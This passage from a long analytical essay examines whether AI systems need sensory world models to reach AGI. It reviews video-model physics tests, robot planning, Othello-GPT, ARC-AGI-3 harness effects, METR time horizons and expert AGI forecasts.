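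V-JEPA scored above chance after training on only 128 hours of instructional videos, and well above it after 1,289 hours. Garrido and colleagues concluded that a learner doesn't need built-in core knowledge to acquire intuitive physics. That is a fair reading of the IntPhys score, although they chose the length of past video that gave the best result for each model and concept.

### A harder test

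Several of the same researchers then built *IntPhys 2* (Bordes, Garrido and colleagues, 2025), the test that Su and colleagues used. It contains 1,416 realistic videos of about ten seconds each, in groups of four. In one group, a silver ball rolls down a path. Two of the videos show possible events, in which the ball bounces off a brick in its way or carries on along a clear path. The other two swap the endings. Each movement is therefore possible in one setting and impossible in the other, so a model can't succeed by reacting to the movement alone.

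| Model | IntPhys | IntPhys 2 |
|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA | 98% | 54% |
| V-JEPA 2 | 87% | 58% |
| Cosmos (video generator) | 85% | 49% |
| VideoMAEv2 (predicts pixels) | 59% | 54% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (multimodal language model) | 56% | 56% |
| People | Not in this comparison | 96% |

The models' scores are generous, because Bordes and colleagues ran most of them about a dozen times with different settings and reported the best run.

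Cosmos scored 85% on the older, easy test, close to V-JEPA 2, even though its codes come from a network trained to rebuild pictures. That test therefore separated LeCun's design from its rivals less clearly than the first comparison had suggested.

Limited memory probably explains part of the failure on IntPhys 2, where objects stay hidden for longer than on the older test. These models typically take in only 16 to 32 frames at once. At eight frames a second, 16 frames cover two seconds, which is as long as the ball in the earlier example stays behind its screen. By the time the ball should reappear, the model has lost every frame that showed it. A lower frame rate covers more time but makes movement jerky, which makes speed harder to judge.

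### The newest scores

Researchers have since trained small classifiers on the internal codes of similar models to test whether information about possible and impossible events is present anywhere in the network, even if the prediction error doesn't reflect it. *The Invisible Hand of Physics* (2026) applied this method to three video generators and several encoders. All of them scored between roughly 55% and 68% on IntPhys 2, and the generators did about as well as the encoders.

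*How Do Video Foundation Models Encode Intuitive Physics?* (2026) reports a score of 78% for V-JEPA 2, using a classifier that can compare moments across time. A simpler classifier on the same model scored 41%. Every score in the comparison is a multiple of 1/51, so the test set probably had only 51 items, and the 78% could easily be off by ten points.

The highest figure, 93.3%, is from Internò and colleagues, who used image encoders instead of a video model. They encoded each frame and measured how smoothly the codes changed from one frame to the next, on the theory that impossible events make the codes change abruptly. Four encoders scored between 59% and 62% individually. The 93.3% comes from combining them with a rule that the paper describes as trusting whichever of the four is most confident.

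That jump is hard to believe. If four detectors are each right 60% of the time and make independent mistakes, at least one of them is right 97% of the time (1 − 0.4⁴). A majority vote among the four would be right only about 65% of the time, with ties settled by a coin toss. The reported result looks much more like the share of pairs that at least one detector got right, which is useless to someone who doesn't already know the answer. This is an inference, since detectors whose mistakes rarely overlapped could beat 65%, but the individual scores are a safer guide. Internò and colleagues don't claim that image encoders understand physics, and they point out that a video played backwards traces the same path through the codes.

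The language-model scores in the IntPhys 2 table are also out of date, because the models tested are now several generations old. *Physis-Lang* (2026) found that GPT-5.5 usually agreed with people about how physically realistic generated videos look. This is a different task from IntPhys 2, but the result suggests that a current model would do better than those of 2025.

### What a large prediction error means

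A model could know some physics and still fail these tests if its prediction error mostly reflects something other than physics. Xu and Cai found that averaging the error over a whole picture can hide the relevant part. *When Does Latent Prediction Error Support Physical Surprise Claims* (Hristov, Slavov and Vasilev, 2026) reports a deeper problem with V-JEPA 2.

The rendered videos showed a ball falling towards either a solid platform or a hole. In both settings, the ball either stopped at the height of the platform or kept falling.

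| | Ball stops | Ball keeps falling |
|---|---|---|
| Solid platform | Possible | Impossible |
| Hole | Impossible | Possible |

On average, V-JEPA 2's error was larger when the ball stopped, in both settings. This is correct over a hole, where the ball should keep falling, but wrong over a platform, which should stop it. The model behaved as though falling things keep falling, whatever is underneath them. With one threshold for calling a video impossible, it was right 81% of the time over holes and 27% over platforms, or 54% overall. It wrongly flagged about 69% of the possible videos.

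Other changes affected the error in ways that have little to do with physics. In a separate set of videos, freezing a clip on a single frame usually produced a larger error than the original movement, while tinting a whole clip produced a smaller one. These results also cast some doubt on the surprise test in the LeWorldModel paper, where moving an object instantly to a random place raised the error reliably and changing its colour did not. When Hristov and colleagues tested LeWorldModel and two similar models, colour changes did raise the error.

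One encouraging result was that those three models made larger errors when given an action that didn't match what happened next, so they had learned that actions have consequences.

### What the codes contain

Joseph, Garrido and colleagues (2026) examined V-JEPA 2 layer by layer in *Interpreting Physics in Video World Models*. A classifier reading the early layers could barely tell possible from impossible IntPhys videos. Its accuracy jumped to between 85% and 95% about a third of the way through the network, then fell again towards the output. An object's speed was readable from the first layers, but its direction of movement was readable only from the point where accuracy jumped.

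In V-JEPA 2, the pattern that carries the ball's direction has almost nothing in common with the pattern that separates possible from impossible events. The network therefore doesn't seem to work like a physics simulator written by an engineer, which would store the direction once and use it for everything. It may have learned a separate trick for each task. Those tricks could work in familiar scenes but fail in unusual ones, which is the concern the "bags of heuristics" critics raised about language models.

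Tan, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked what a network has to predict to learn a hidden property, in *What Can Latent World Models Know?* In their simulation, a robot finger pushes objects that look identical but differ in mass, drag and stiffness. They trained several latent models and tried to read the stiffness from the models' codes. An estimate scores 0 if it is no better than guessing the average and 1 if it is perfect.

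| What the network receives | What it must predict | Stiffness |
|---|---|---|
| Images | Its own future codes | −0.03 |
| Images, touch and the finger's movement | Its own future codes | −0.01 |
| Images | Future codes and touch | 0.43 |
| Images, touch and the finger's movement | Future codes, touch and the finger's movement | 0.50 |

An ordinary network trained directly to estimate stiffness from the same sensors scored 0.78, so the sensor data contained information about stiffness. The model in the second row received data from every contact but retained no readable information about stiffness, apparently because predicting its own codes didn't require it. Tan and colleagues found the same pattern for force in recordings from real robots.

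This is a drawback of latent prediction. A network that can leave out details such as floorboards can also leave out how hard a cup is, which supports the Shanghai team's view that some reconstruction is a useful check. The remedy is fairly simple, though, since designers can train the network to predict touch as well.

Even when a property can be read from a model's codes, the model may not use it correctly. The codes in one of Tan and colleagues' models gave the drag on a gliding object almost perfectly, yet the model predicted that objects with more drag would glide further.

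### Planning with a robot arm

An imperfect world model can still be good enough for a robot to act on. The best-known example is Meta's V-JEPA 2 paper, from June 2025. Meta trained an encoder on internet video, then kept it fixed while a new predictor learned the effects of a robot's movements. The predictor trained on less than 62 hours of video from a public collection of robot-arm recordings, with no labels for success or failure.

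The robot gets its goal as a photograph, for example of a cup in its new place, and plans as follows:

1. Encode the current camera image and the goal image.
2. Make up many random sequences of movements and predict the code that each would lead to.
3. Keep the sequences whose predicted code is closest to the goal's, and make up new ones similar to them.
4. After several rounds, carry out the first movement of the best sequence, look again and start over.

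The researchers tried this on robot arms in two laboratories that had supplied none of the training data. The arm always reached the target position. It grasped a cup in 65% of attempts and a box in 25%. When it was also given photographs of the intermediate steps, it picked up a cup and put it down elsewhere in 80% of attempts, and a box in 65%. Planning one movement took about 16 seconds, and performance depended on the camera's position.

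The small amount of robot data is impressive. It fits LeCun's argument about the teenager who learns to drive in 20 hours, because the model learned mostly from video. But the tasks were simple, and a person had to supply the intermediate photographs. Planning far ahead is hard for these models because each predicted code becomes the input for the next prediction, so errors build up. LeWorldModel plans in under a second, up to 48 times faster than one competing model, but Maes and colleagues also list short planning horizons among its limits.

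### Dreamer

Danijar Hafner's Dreamer agents practise inside a learned world model. An agent first plays a game for a while, recording images, actions and rewards. It uses these recordings to train a model that compresses each image and predicts the next compressed state and the reward. The agent then tries out actions inside the model and becomes more likely to choose those that lead to more predicted reward. Afterwards, it returns to the real game to collect new recordings. Unlike a JEPA, the model also learns to reconstruct images, which guards against collapse.

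The third version of Dreamer handled more than 150 tasks with the same settings and was the first program to find diamonds in the video game Minecraft without human examples. Reaching a diamond takes a long chain of steps, such as cutting wood and making tools. In 2022 Hafner and colleagues put an earlier version in a four-legged robot, which learned to roll over, stand up and walk in about an hour without a simulator. Dreamer 4, from 2025, learned Minecraft entirely from recordings of people playing and reached diamonds in under 1% of attempts.

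It would be natural to conclude that these agents have accurate models of their worlds. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026), in *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, checked this on three of the simplest tasks available, such as balancing a pole on a cart. They call a model faithful if predicting and encoding can be done in either order:

prediction(code of state, action) = code of the state that really follows

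A faithful model must also give different states different codes. LeWorldModel wasn't faithful, and neither were DreamerV3 and a similar agent called TD-MPC2, although those two scored well on the tasks. When the models learned from images, their predictions drifted from the truth within 30 steps, which is 0.6 seconds of simulated time on the pole task.

The codes recorded the positions of objects quite accurately. Their main weakness was that they recorded speed much less accurately, and a learner needs speed to predict when the ball will emerge from behind its screen.

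So a machine can do a task well with a poor world model, at least when the task is narrow and the machine constantly gets new observations. That is evidence against a strict version of the first premise in the case against Kurzweil. But Jonathan Richens and colleagues have argued formally that any agent able to pursue a wide enough range of goals must have learned a world model, whether or not its designers built one in. The two findings are compatible because three simple tasks are far from general competence. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider also suggest that some of the missing knowledge may be in the part of the agent that chooses actions.

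### The shortage of robot data

Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at Berkeley, estimated in 2025 that a person would need about 100,000 years to read the text used to train a large language model. That fits a training set of 15 trillion tokens, or about 11 trillion words, which would take some 90,000 years to read nonstop at 230 words a minute. No comparable dataset exists for robots. InternW0 was trained on about 7,200 hours of recordings, or less than one year.

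Collecting experience with real robots is expensive for reasons that don't apply to text. Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026) point out in *Physical AI* that each attempt uses up time and equipment, and often needs a person to supervise it and put everything back afterwards. A failed attempt may also break the object the robot is handling.

Rodney Brooks thinks the data is also of the wrong kind. In a September 2025 essay he argued that humanoid robots will not become dexterous by learning from video, because a human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors and video does not record what they detect. Tan and colleagues' stiffness experiment gives this some support, since a model trained only on images had no readable trace of how stiff an object was. But a model trained with touch as well did learn something about stiffness, even though it received only images at run time, so a robot may not need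 a sensor everywhere a person has one.

The data argument has three main replies. The first is simulation, which gives robots unlimited practice at no risk and has worked very well for walking. It works less well for folding cloth or squeezing a sponge, because small errors in simulated contact add up.

Fleets of working robots could also collect data, as Goldberg himself proposes. He would use conventional engineering to make robots useful enough to sell, then learn from the data they record. Ten thousand robots working 16 hours a day would gather about 58 million hours of data a year, and would take about 15 years to gather 100,000 years' worth. A hundred thousand robots would need 18 months. An hour of robot work is hardly equivalent to an hour of reading, so these figures show only that closing the gap depends as much on money and deployment as on science.

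### Learning from people's hands

The third reply is to film people at work, with cameras on their heads or in their glasses. This is cheap, but human hands are faster than a robot's grippers and shaped differently. A robot that copies human movements directly learns movements it can't perform.

In *EGOWAM*, Li, Yin and colleagues (2026) tried to get around this problem by training a network to choose actions and, as a second task, to predict how the scene would change. A cup ends up on a saucer whether a person or a robot puts it there, so the network can learn to predict from human video even where the movements don't transfer. They compared versions of the network that differed only in what they had to predict. The two-armed robot put a cup on a saucer, folded a T-shirt and packed groceries, after 300 to 360 remote-control demonstrations of each task.

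Adding human video often worsened the performance of robots that only learned to copy actions. It helped robots that also learned to predict the scene, and how much it helped depended on what they predicted. Predicting future frames in a form designed for reconstructing the images helped only a little. Predicting the features of a pretrained image encoder improved results with new objects and new settings by up to four times. Predicting how points move in three dimensions worked best in familiar conditions, with gains of 20% to 30%.

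This is better evidence for LeCun's position on pixels than the child-video experiments, but it doesn't show a robot learning from the senses with little built in. The useful features came from a network that had already trained on a huge number of images, and the three-dimensional targets came from a separate tracking program and the glasses' own measurements of head movement. Predicting the scene helps the robot learn, but prediction is switched off when the robot is operating, so it never consults a predicted future before acting.

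InternW0 does use its predictions while working. A large network slowly predicts future video, and a smaller one turns the latest prediction and the newest camera image into movements. Video of people trains only the large network, while robot recordings train both. For jobs that depend on contact, InternW0 also uses force and touch sensors and predicts their signals. Tan and colleagues' results suggest that this is a good approach. InternW0's makers tested it on a 15-stage chemical synthesis and on using a pipette.

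### Unfamiliar kitchens

A laboratory bench changes little from day to day, but a household robot has to work in kitchens it has never seen. In October 2026, Gao and colleagues still listed this kind of generalisation among the fundamental open challenges. A robot may recognise a new cup but be unable to work out how to grip it. If it drops the cup, the cause could be its estimate of the cup's position, its choice of grip or a delay in its movements.

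The American company Physical Intelligence ran one of the more direct tests in 2025, with a model called π0.5. It put robots in homes that were not in the training data and gave them jobs such as putting dishes in a sink and making a bed. The robots often succeeded, although the company conceded that the model made plenty of mistakes. Only about 400 hours of the training data came from the robot's own recordings in homes, and the rest came from other robots, images and text.

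The company also varied the number of homes in the training data. Performance in new homes improved with more training homes, and with about a hundred it came close to that of a model trained in the test homes themselves. If harder jobs follow the same pattern, which nobody has shown, coping with new kitchens is mostly what Armstrong and Sotala call grind, and money will shorten the wait. A model that has learned to clear tables by training in a hundred kitchens may not have learned, as a child has, that a ball hidden behind a screen still exists.

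## Whether language models can do without sensory learning

Video models and robots have not yet learned what a child knows about hidden objects. That would matter less for AGI if a machine could get its world model from text instead. Networks trained only on sequences of symbols learn some of the structure behind them, though often no more than their training task requires. The best current system can work out the rules of an unfamiliar computer game in fewer moves than a typical person. But it doesn't keep learning from its work as a person does, and the games are much more orderly than a physical setting such as a kitchen.

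### The case against text

LeCun's main argument is that people rarely write down what everybody knows. On Lex Fridman's podcast in January 2022, he gave the example that if you push a table, an object resting on it moves too. He believed that no text explained this and said that even a future "GPT-5000" would never learn it from text. About a year later, chatbots were correctly answering what happens to the object. By then his example was on the internet, so a right answer proves little. But a model can also infer unstated facts from the many texts that depend on them, such as stories in which somebody knocks a table and spills the coffee.

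He also argues that errors build up, because a language model writes one token at a time and each token depends on the earlier ones. If every token has a chance *e* of sending the answer off course, then:

P(still on course after n tokens) = (1 − e)ⁿ

If a model gets one token in a thousand wrong, its answer has a 37% chance of still being correct after 1,000 tokens and a 0.005% chance after 10,000. The formula assumes that a model never recovers from a mistake, but current models often do recover, by checking their work, running their code or starting again.

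Sutton, who wrote *The Bitter Lesson*, raised a different objection in *Richard Sutton*, a September 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He said that a language model can predict what a person would say, but not what will happen. A learner with a true world model predicts the result of an action, sees the result and corrects itself. When a user's reply differs from what a chatbot predicted, nothing in the network changes. Sutton also argues that language models have no goals, because predicting the next token has no effect on the world.

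LeCun and Sutton both reject text as the starting point, but LeCun emphasises watching, while Sutton wants a machine that acts, sees what happens and learns to get more reward. Sutton thinks infants learn this way, by waving their arms and moving their eyes, and he calls language "a small veneer" on abilities that people share with squirrels. Like LeCun, he has a stake in the answer, because he and his former student Khurram Javed have founded a company, Oak Lab, to build machines that learn from experience.

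### What text already contains

The usual reply is that the people who wrote the text had already done the perceiving and acting. Patel borrowed the example of Arctic seal hunting from the anthropologist Joseph Henrich. Nobody could work out alone how to hunt a seal there and prepare it safely, so young hunters copy their elders and get the results of earlier generations' experiments. Text passes on results in the same way. Sutton accepted Henrich's account but considered copying a small addition to trial and error.

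Text can also be a useful starting point for learning from experience. AI companies now train language models further by rewarding them for correct proofs and working programs. These models reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and Patel argues that they could not have done so by trial and error from scratch, because they first had to imitate people well enough to get some answers right. Training with rewards gives a model a goal and a way to find out whether it was right, which answers much of Sutton's objection in subjects where a computer can check the answer. Sutton replies that mathematics is a special case because its consequences can be calculated, whereas people have to learn the consequences of physical actions by observing them.

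People blind from birth show how much anyone can learn about the visual world second-hand. In 1985 the psychologists Barbara Landau and Lila Gleitman described a blind three-year-old who raised her hands when told to "look up", whereas sighted children wearing blindfolds tilted their heads. She had apparently worked out a sensible meaning for "look", which was to explore with her hands.

In 2019 Judy Kim, Giulia Elli and Marina Bedny compared what blind and sighted adults knew about the appearance of animals. The two groups largely agreed about size, shape and skin texture, and disagreed most about colour. If blind people simply remembered descriptions, we would expect more agreement about colour, because sighted people found it the easiest of these features to put into words. The blind participants seemed instead to infer an animal's appearance from its kind and habitat. A later study from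 Bedny's laboratory found that blind and sighted people agree about which kinds of object have a typical colour, as lemons do and cars don't, even when the objects are invented.

This is good evidence that language and inference can replace a missing sense, but weaker evidence that they can replace all the senses, since blind people still touch, hear and move. The most capable "language models" are not a clean test of this either, because they also train on images.

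### Othello and the streets of Manhattan

Small networks trained only on symbols make a cleaner test. In the board game Othello, players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8 by 8 board and flip any opposing discs that they trap in a line. *Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022) describes Othello-GPT, a network trained on lists of moves from 20 million random games. It was never given the board or the rules. Its first choice of next move was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% for an untrained network. Another copy, trained without any games that began with one of the four opening moves, chose an illegal move 0.02% of the time, so it hadn't simply memorised games.

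Li and colleagues then trained a small classifier to read the state of each square from the network's internal activity. At the best layer it misread about 1.7% of squares, compared with about 26% for an untrained network. They also altered the activity so that the classifier read one disc as the opposite colour, and the network's predicted moves changed to match the altered board. Othello-GPT therefore used this information about the board to choose its moves.

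Later work strengthened the result. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) reported that an even simpler classifier can read the board if it labels discs "mine" and "yours" instead of black and white. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) recovered the board layout from seven language models with up to 99% accuracy.

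Choosing legal moves is a weak test of a world model, though. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a game in which two players drop discs into seven columns, each with room for 1,000, until every column is full. A program that picks columns at random makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions, even though it has no information about the board.

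Vafa and his colleagues therefore tested more than the next move. A network that has learned a street map should allow the same onward journeys after any two routes that end at the same corner. After routes that end at different corners, it should allow different journeys, though the difference may only appear after several turns. They trained networks on turn-by-turn directions for taxi rides in Manhattan, which they represented as 4,580 junctions and 9,846 streets. Nearly every turn the networks chose was possible, and they usually found the shortest route. But the street map implied by their answers had roads running in impossible directions and flyovers that don't exist. The networks' routes failed when the researchers added detours.

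In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa, Chang and colleagues tried the same idea on physics. They trained a network on the orbits of planets in 10 million simulated solar systems, and it predicted later positions almost perfectly. They then trained it a little more, to output the force on each planet. Newton's law gives that force as:

F = G × m₁ × m₂ ÷ r²

Here m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and its sun, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. The researchers used a program to search for the formula that best described the network's answers. For one group of solar systems, the formula made force proportional to cos(cos(2.19 × m₁)), which is nonsense, and each of four other groups produced a different formula. When the researchers used a comparison model that received the true masses, positions and speeds, the program found Newton's law every time.

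The same team found a likely explanation in Othello. When they trained a network to draw the whole board, it often drew a wrong board that had exactly the same legal moves as the real one. It had kept only the information it needed to choose a move. This is compatible with Li's result, because an error rate of 1.7% is about one wrong square per board.

These were small networks, each trained on one narrow task. A large language model is trained to predict engineering textbooks, physics homework and arguments about both, so Newton's law is more useful for its predictions, and it can usually apply the law when asked. But it learned the law from the writing of people who had read Newton. The orbit experiment suggests that it wouldn't have discovered the law just by learning to predict accurately. That is a bigger problem for a machine that has to discover new physics than for one that has to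 do ordinary work.

### A theorem about general agents

As mentioned earlier, *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that a sufficiently general agent must have learned a world model.

The proof works by offering the agent bets. Suppose a cup falls off a table with probability *p* when the agent pushes it, and somebody puts it back each time. The agent must choose between two goals, that the cup falls at most *k* times in a long series of pushes or that it falls more than *k* times. Its first move shows which goal it chose. If p is 30%, a competent agent switches from one goal to the other when k is about 30% of the pushes. By varying k, an observer can read p from the agent's choices alone. The error is at most:

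√( 2p(1 − p) ÷ ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

*n* is the number of steps in the longest goals the agent can handle, and *δ* is how far it may fall short of the best possible success rate. With *p* at 30%, goals of 101 steps and a shortfall of 10%, the estimate is within about 7 percentage points of the true value. With goals of 10,001 steps, it is within 0.7 points.

The theorem assumes that the agent sees the whole state of its environment, never chooses at random, and lives in a finite world with fixed rules where it can always get back to any earlier state. The last condition fails if, for example, a cup can be smashed and not restored. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the result to agents that choose at random and environments with hidden parts, and shows that the agent needs to master far fewer goals. In a small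 simulated world, Richens and colleagues also used their method to recover fairly accurate models even from agents that failed completely at some goals.

According to a second theorem in the same paper, an agent that cares only about the immediate result of its next action doesn't need a world model. The theorems don't show whether an agent uses its world model to plan. They support the premise, in the case against Kurzweil, that AGI needs a world model, but they don't show whether that model can come from text. They also apply only to the environment in which the agent is competent, so an agent that can do anything on a computer must have a good model of computers but might know little about cups.

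### ARC-AGI-3

*ARC-AGI-3* (2026) is a set of small turn-based games that tests whether a system can build a model of an unfamiliar environment. The games come without instructions, so players have to work out the rules and the goal by trying things, and then plan. Players need only the kind of core knowledge that psychologists attribute to infants, such as knowledge of objects. A system's score depends on how many actions it needs compared with people.

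ARC Prize, the organisation behind the test, first tried the games on about 500 members of the public. People solved every game, though not everyone solved them all. The scoring penalises wasted moves and unfinished levels, so OpenAI estimates that the average tester would score 48%. Machines began far behind and caught up within six months. The scores below all come from the same standard set-up.

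| System | Date of score (2026) | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, the best at launch | March | 0.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 30.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% |

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* also gives Astra a score of 99.9%. The gap between its two scores comes from the harness, the program that connects a model to the game and controls how much of its history the model can see. In *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), OpenAI complained that the standard harness discarded a model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest part of the record once the history passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised the old history instead, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.

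ARC Prize now reports results from both arrangements. It prefers the standard harness for comparing companies because every model gets the same simple interface and must decide what to write in its notes. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including TNW's own, had compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, although the scores came from different harnesses. With reasoning turned off, Astra scored 96.7% in the harness that uses OpenAI's settings and 35.2% in the standard one.

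The standard score is the right one for ranking models, but the higher score is arguably more relevant to whether a machine can learn an unfamiliar game, since a person taking the test doesn't forget their reasoning after every move. Strands Agents has since claimed 99.95% for Claude Opus 5 with its own harness. Although this is a vendor's own result, it suggests that poor memory accounted for much of the earlier failure.

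With OpenAI's settings, Astra used fewer actions than the median successful person on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected people to stay ahead on this measure. Astra wrote compact notes on where objects were, what each control did and what to do next. In a separate test that allowed it to run code, it wrote one program to solve a game's mazes and another to check its predictions against what happened.

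This is a problem for Sutton's claim that language models don't adjust when events surprise them, because Astra did adjust, within a single game and without any change to its weights. It is less of a problem for LeCun. The games supply each picture as a grid in text form, so Astra never had to find objects in raw video. Their rules are also fixed, and a move always has the same effect. ARC Prize does not claim that Astra is AGI, and acknowledges that the games lack the complexity of the real world.

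### Longer tasks and research mathematics

The research group METR estimates the length of task that an AI system can complete half the time, where length is the time a skilled person would take. METR puts this "time horizon" at about 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and at least 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview, which it evaluated three years later. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable because its tasks are too short. The tasks are mostly software work, so they provide little evidence about physical skills.

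LeCun's formula helps interpret these figures. In 2025 the philosopher Toby Ord suggested that an AI agent might have a constant chance of failing in each minute of a task. If so, a system that succeeds half the time at 16-hour tasks would succeed 80% of the time at five-hour tasks, but would reach 99% only at tasks of about 14 minutes. Errors still build up, as LeCun said, but the error rate has fallen so far that his formula no longer rules out an agent doing a useful day's work.

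Progress in mathematics has been even faster. When Epoch AI launched FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level problems, in July 2025, the best score was about 5%. OpenAI claims that Astra scores 98% on a corrected version. It also says that GPT-5.6 Sol solved the cycle double cover conjecture, an old question about networks of points and lines. In October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model. Many include proofs that a computer has checked, and OpenAI warns that the others could contain errors.

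Armstrong and Sotala used the proof of a famous conjecture as their example of an insight whose timing nobody can predict. Machines can now apparently produce some insights of this kind without having learned as a child does. Sutton's distinction still applies, because a mathematician can test an idea without touching anything. These results are strong evidence against the premise that AGI needs learning from the senses if AGI means expert desk work, but much weaker evidence if it has to include a surgeon's skills.

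### Continual learning, data efficiency and reliability

A person who starts a new job gets better at it for months, whereas a language model's weights normally stay fixed after training. Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, a 2026 interview, explains that companies don't keep training because updating a network on one new example can damage much of what it had learned, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. The programming company Cursor avoids this by pooling data from many users and updating its model in batches, but that doesn't let one user teach the model something specific.

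Sutton calls the problem "totally curable". He and Javed would give every weight its own learning rate, so that most weights barely move when a new example arrives, and would keep adding new units with random weights. They haven't yet shown that this works in a large language model, and Javed thinks it would require training a new one from scratch. He doesn't object to training on human text first, but he thinks learning shouldn't stop there. MuZero learned a model of Go and planned with it, so Sutton overstates when he says the field has no examples of a machine that does this. Javed's narrower claim, that no machine does this with abstract concepts it discovered itself, is easier to defend.

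Astra's notes are a partial substitute for continual learning. Patel compared this approach to teaching the saxophone by letting a student try once, sending them away and writing instructions for the next one. Notes work well for the rules of a puzzle, which fit in a few lines. They would probably work less well for skills that people can't put into words, including many physical skills.

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, thinks the deeper problem is that models generalise much worse than people. In a November 2025 interview with Patel, he compared two students of competitive programming. One practises for 10,000 hours and memorises every technique, and the other practises for 100 hours and also does well. He expects the second to have the better career, and thinks today's models are like the first.

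Sutskever also gave a reason to doubt that people learn quickly only because of what they inherit. Animals have had hundreds of millions of years to evolve abilities for seeing and walking, but people have had hardly any time to evolve abilities for mathematics or programming. Even so, people learn both from far less material than a model needs. Sutskever concludes that people probably have a better general method of learning. If he is right, engineers may not have to repeat much of evolution's search, but they do have to find that method. A sceptic could answer that mathematics reuses older abilities, such as a sense of space.

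Andrej Karpathy, who led AI development at Tesla and was one of OpenAI's first researchers, stressed reliability in an October 2025 interview with Patel. At Tesla he had found that getting from 90% to 99% reliability took about as much work as building a demonstration that worked 90% of the time, and getting from 99% to 99.9% took about as much again. He also calls language models "ghosts" that imitate what people wrote on the internet, unlike animals, which evolution prepared for life. He suspects that models remember too many facts and would reason better with fewer.

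Both interviews predate the 2026 results on games and mathematics, which weaken any claim that models can't cope with something new. Those results have little effect on Sutskever's point about data, because Astra learned a new game in few moves only after training on far more text than anybody could read.

### AI systems that do AI research

AI systems might help to find a better learning method, if that is what is missing. Anthropic says that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company added to its own software in May 2026. It also says that by August Claude "led" 26% of its AI research and development under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic used its own models to rate how much of the work Claude led. In September OpenAI said it had built an "automated research intern", which can do well-defined tasks that would take a researcher a few days. People still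 choose the research priorities, and more than half of the successful tasks that lasted four to eight hours needed a person to step in.

Independent evidence is less impressive. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents the questions behind two unpublished research papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that AI tools raised programmers' coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%.

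One reason for such gaps is that the work agents don't speed up limits how quickly the whole job can be done. Suppose a research project takes a year, and agents do 80% of the work ten times faster while people do the rest at the old speed. The project then takes about three and a half months. Even if the agents were infinitely fast, it would take almost two and a half months. If people still had to do half the work, it would take at least six months.

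The search for a learning method suits machines in some ways. The Zero-shot World Model, for instance, takes little enough compute to train that an agent could try many variations and score each one automatically. In 2025 a team at Google DeepMind reported in *Nature* that a computer search had found a new rule for reinforcement learning, which did better on a standard set of Atari games than the rules people had designed. This is direct evidence that machines can improve a learning method when they can score each version.

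Progress in learning a world model is harder to score. Several video models did well on a physics test without having learned much physics, and an agent searching for high scores would find more models like them. Testing ideas on real robots would also remain slow, even if an agent wrote the code quickly. But agents could be useful without inventing anything. If the missing idea is already in a neglected paper, a system that can cheaply rebuild published methods and try them at a larger scale could find it sooner than people would.

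## What experts and forecasters now expect

Recent forecasts put human-level AI anywhere between 2027 and the end of the century. Differing definitions explain little of that range. Forecasters predicting roughly the same thing, a machine that can do all desk work, still differ by more than twenty years. In one survey, a group of researchers gave dates 56 years apart in response to two wordings of the question.

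### Four groups of forecasters

For *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute asked AI experts and superforecasters (people with excellent records in forecasting tournaments) when most of its panel would agree that AGI exists. The survey ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026. It defined AGI as a commercial system that can outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system must do so on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in each job, for no more than five times the cost of human labour.

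The median expert gave an 80% chance of this happening before 2100. Assuming it does, the median expert expected it in 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and 75% by 2065. The superforecasters' median was 2047. Multiplying the experts' figures by the 80% chance that it happens before 2100 gives an overall chance of roughly 20% by 2039 and 40% by 2050, reaching 50% in the late 2050s.

In AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, researchers who publish at leading AI conferences put a 50% chance on machines doing every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. The date was 2061 in AI Impacts' 2016 survey, 2059 in 2022 and 2047 in 2023. AI Impacts collected the latest answers in December 2024 and published them in September 2026, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). Only about 10% of the people invited replied, and the survey probably includes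 too few researchers from the leading AI companies, which publish less than they used to.

Metaculus, a forecasting site open to anyone, has two long-running questions about when AGI will arrive. The easier one requires a single system to pass a typed Turing test, do well on a language test and a school mathematics exam, and learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* from the screen in under 100 hours of play. The harder one requires a two-hour Turing test with pictures and sound, high scores on exams and programming problems, and the ability to assemble a model car with a robot. In late July 2026, the median forecast was August 2028 for the easier question and October 2032 for the harder one.

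The AI Futures Project, a small research group, is best known for *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research. Its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 10 November 2026) forecasts that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless somebody deliberately slows development. The term means, roughly, AI good enough that a company would rather have only AI researchers than the best human researchers without AI. The update also gives a 35% to 65% chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028.

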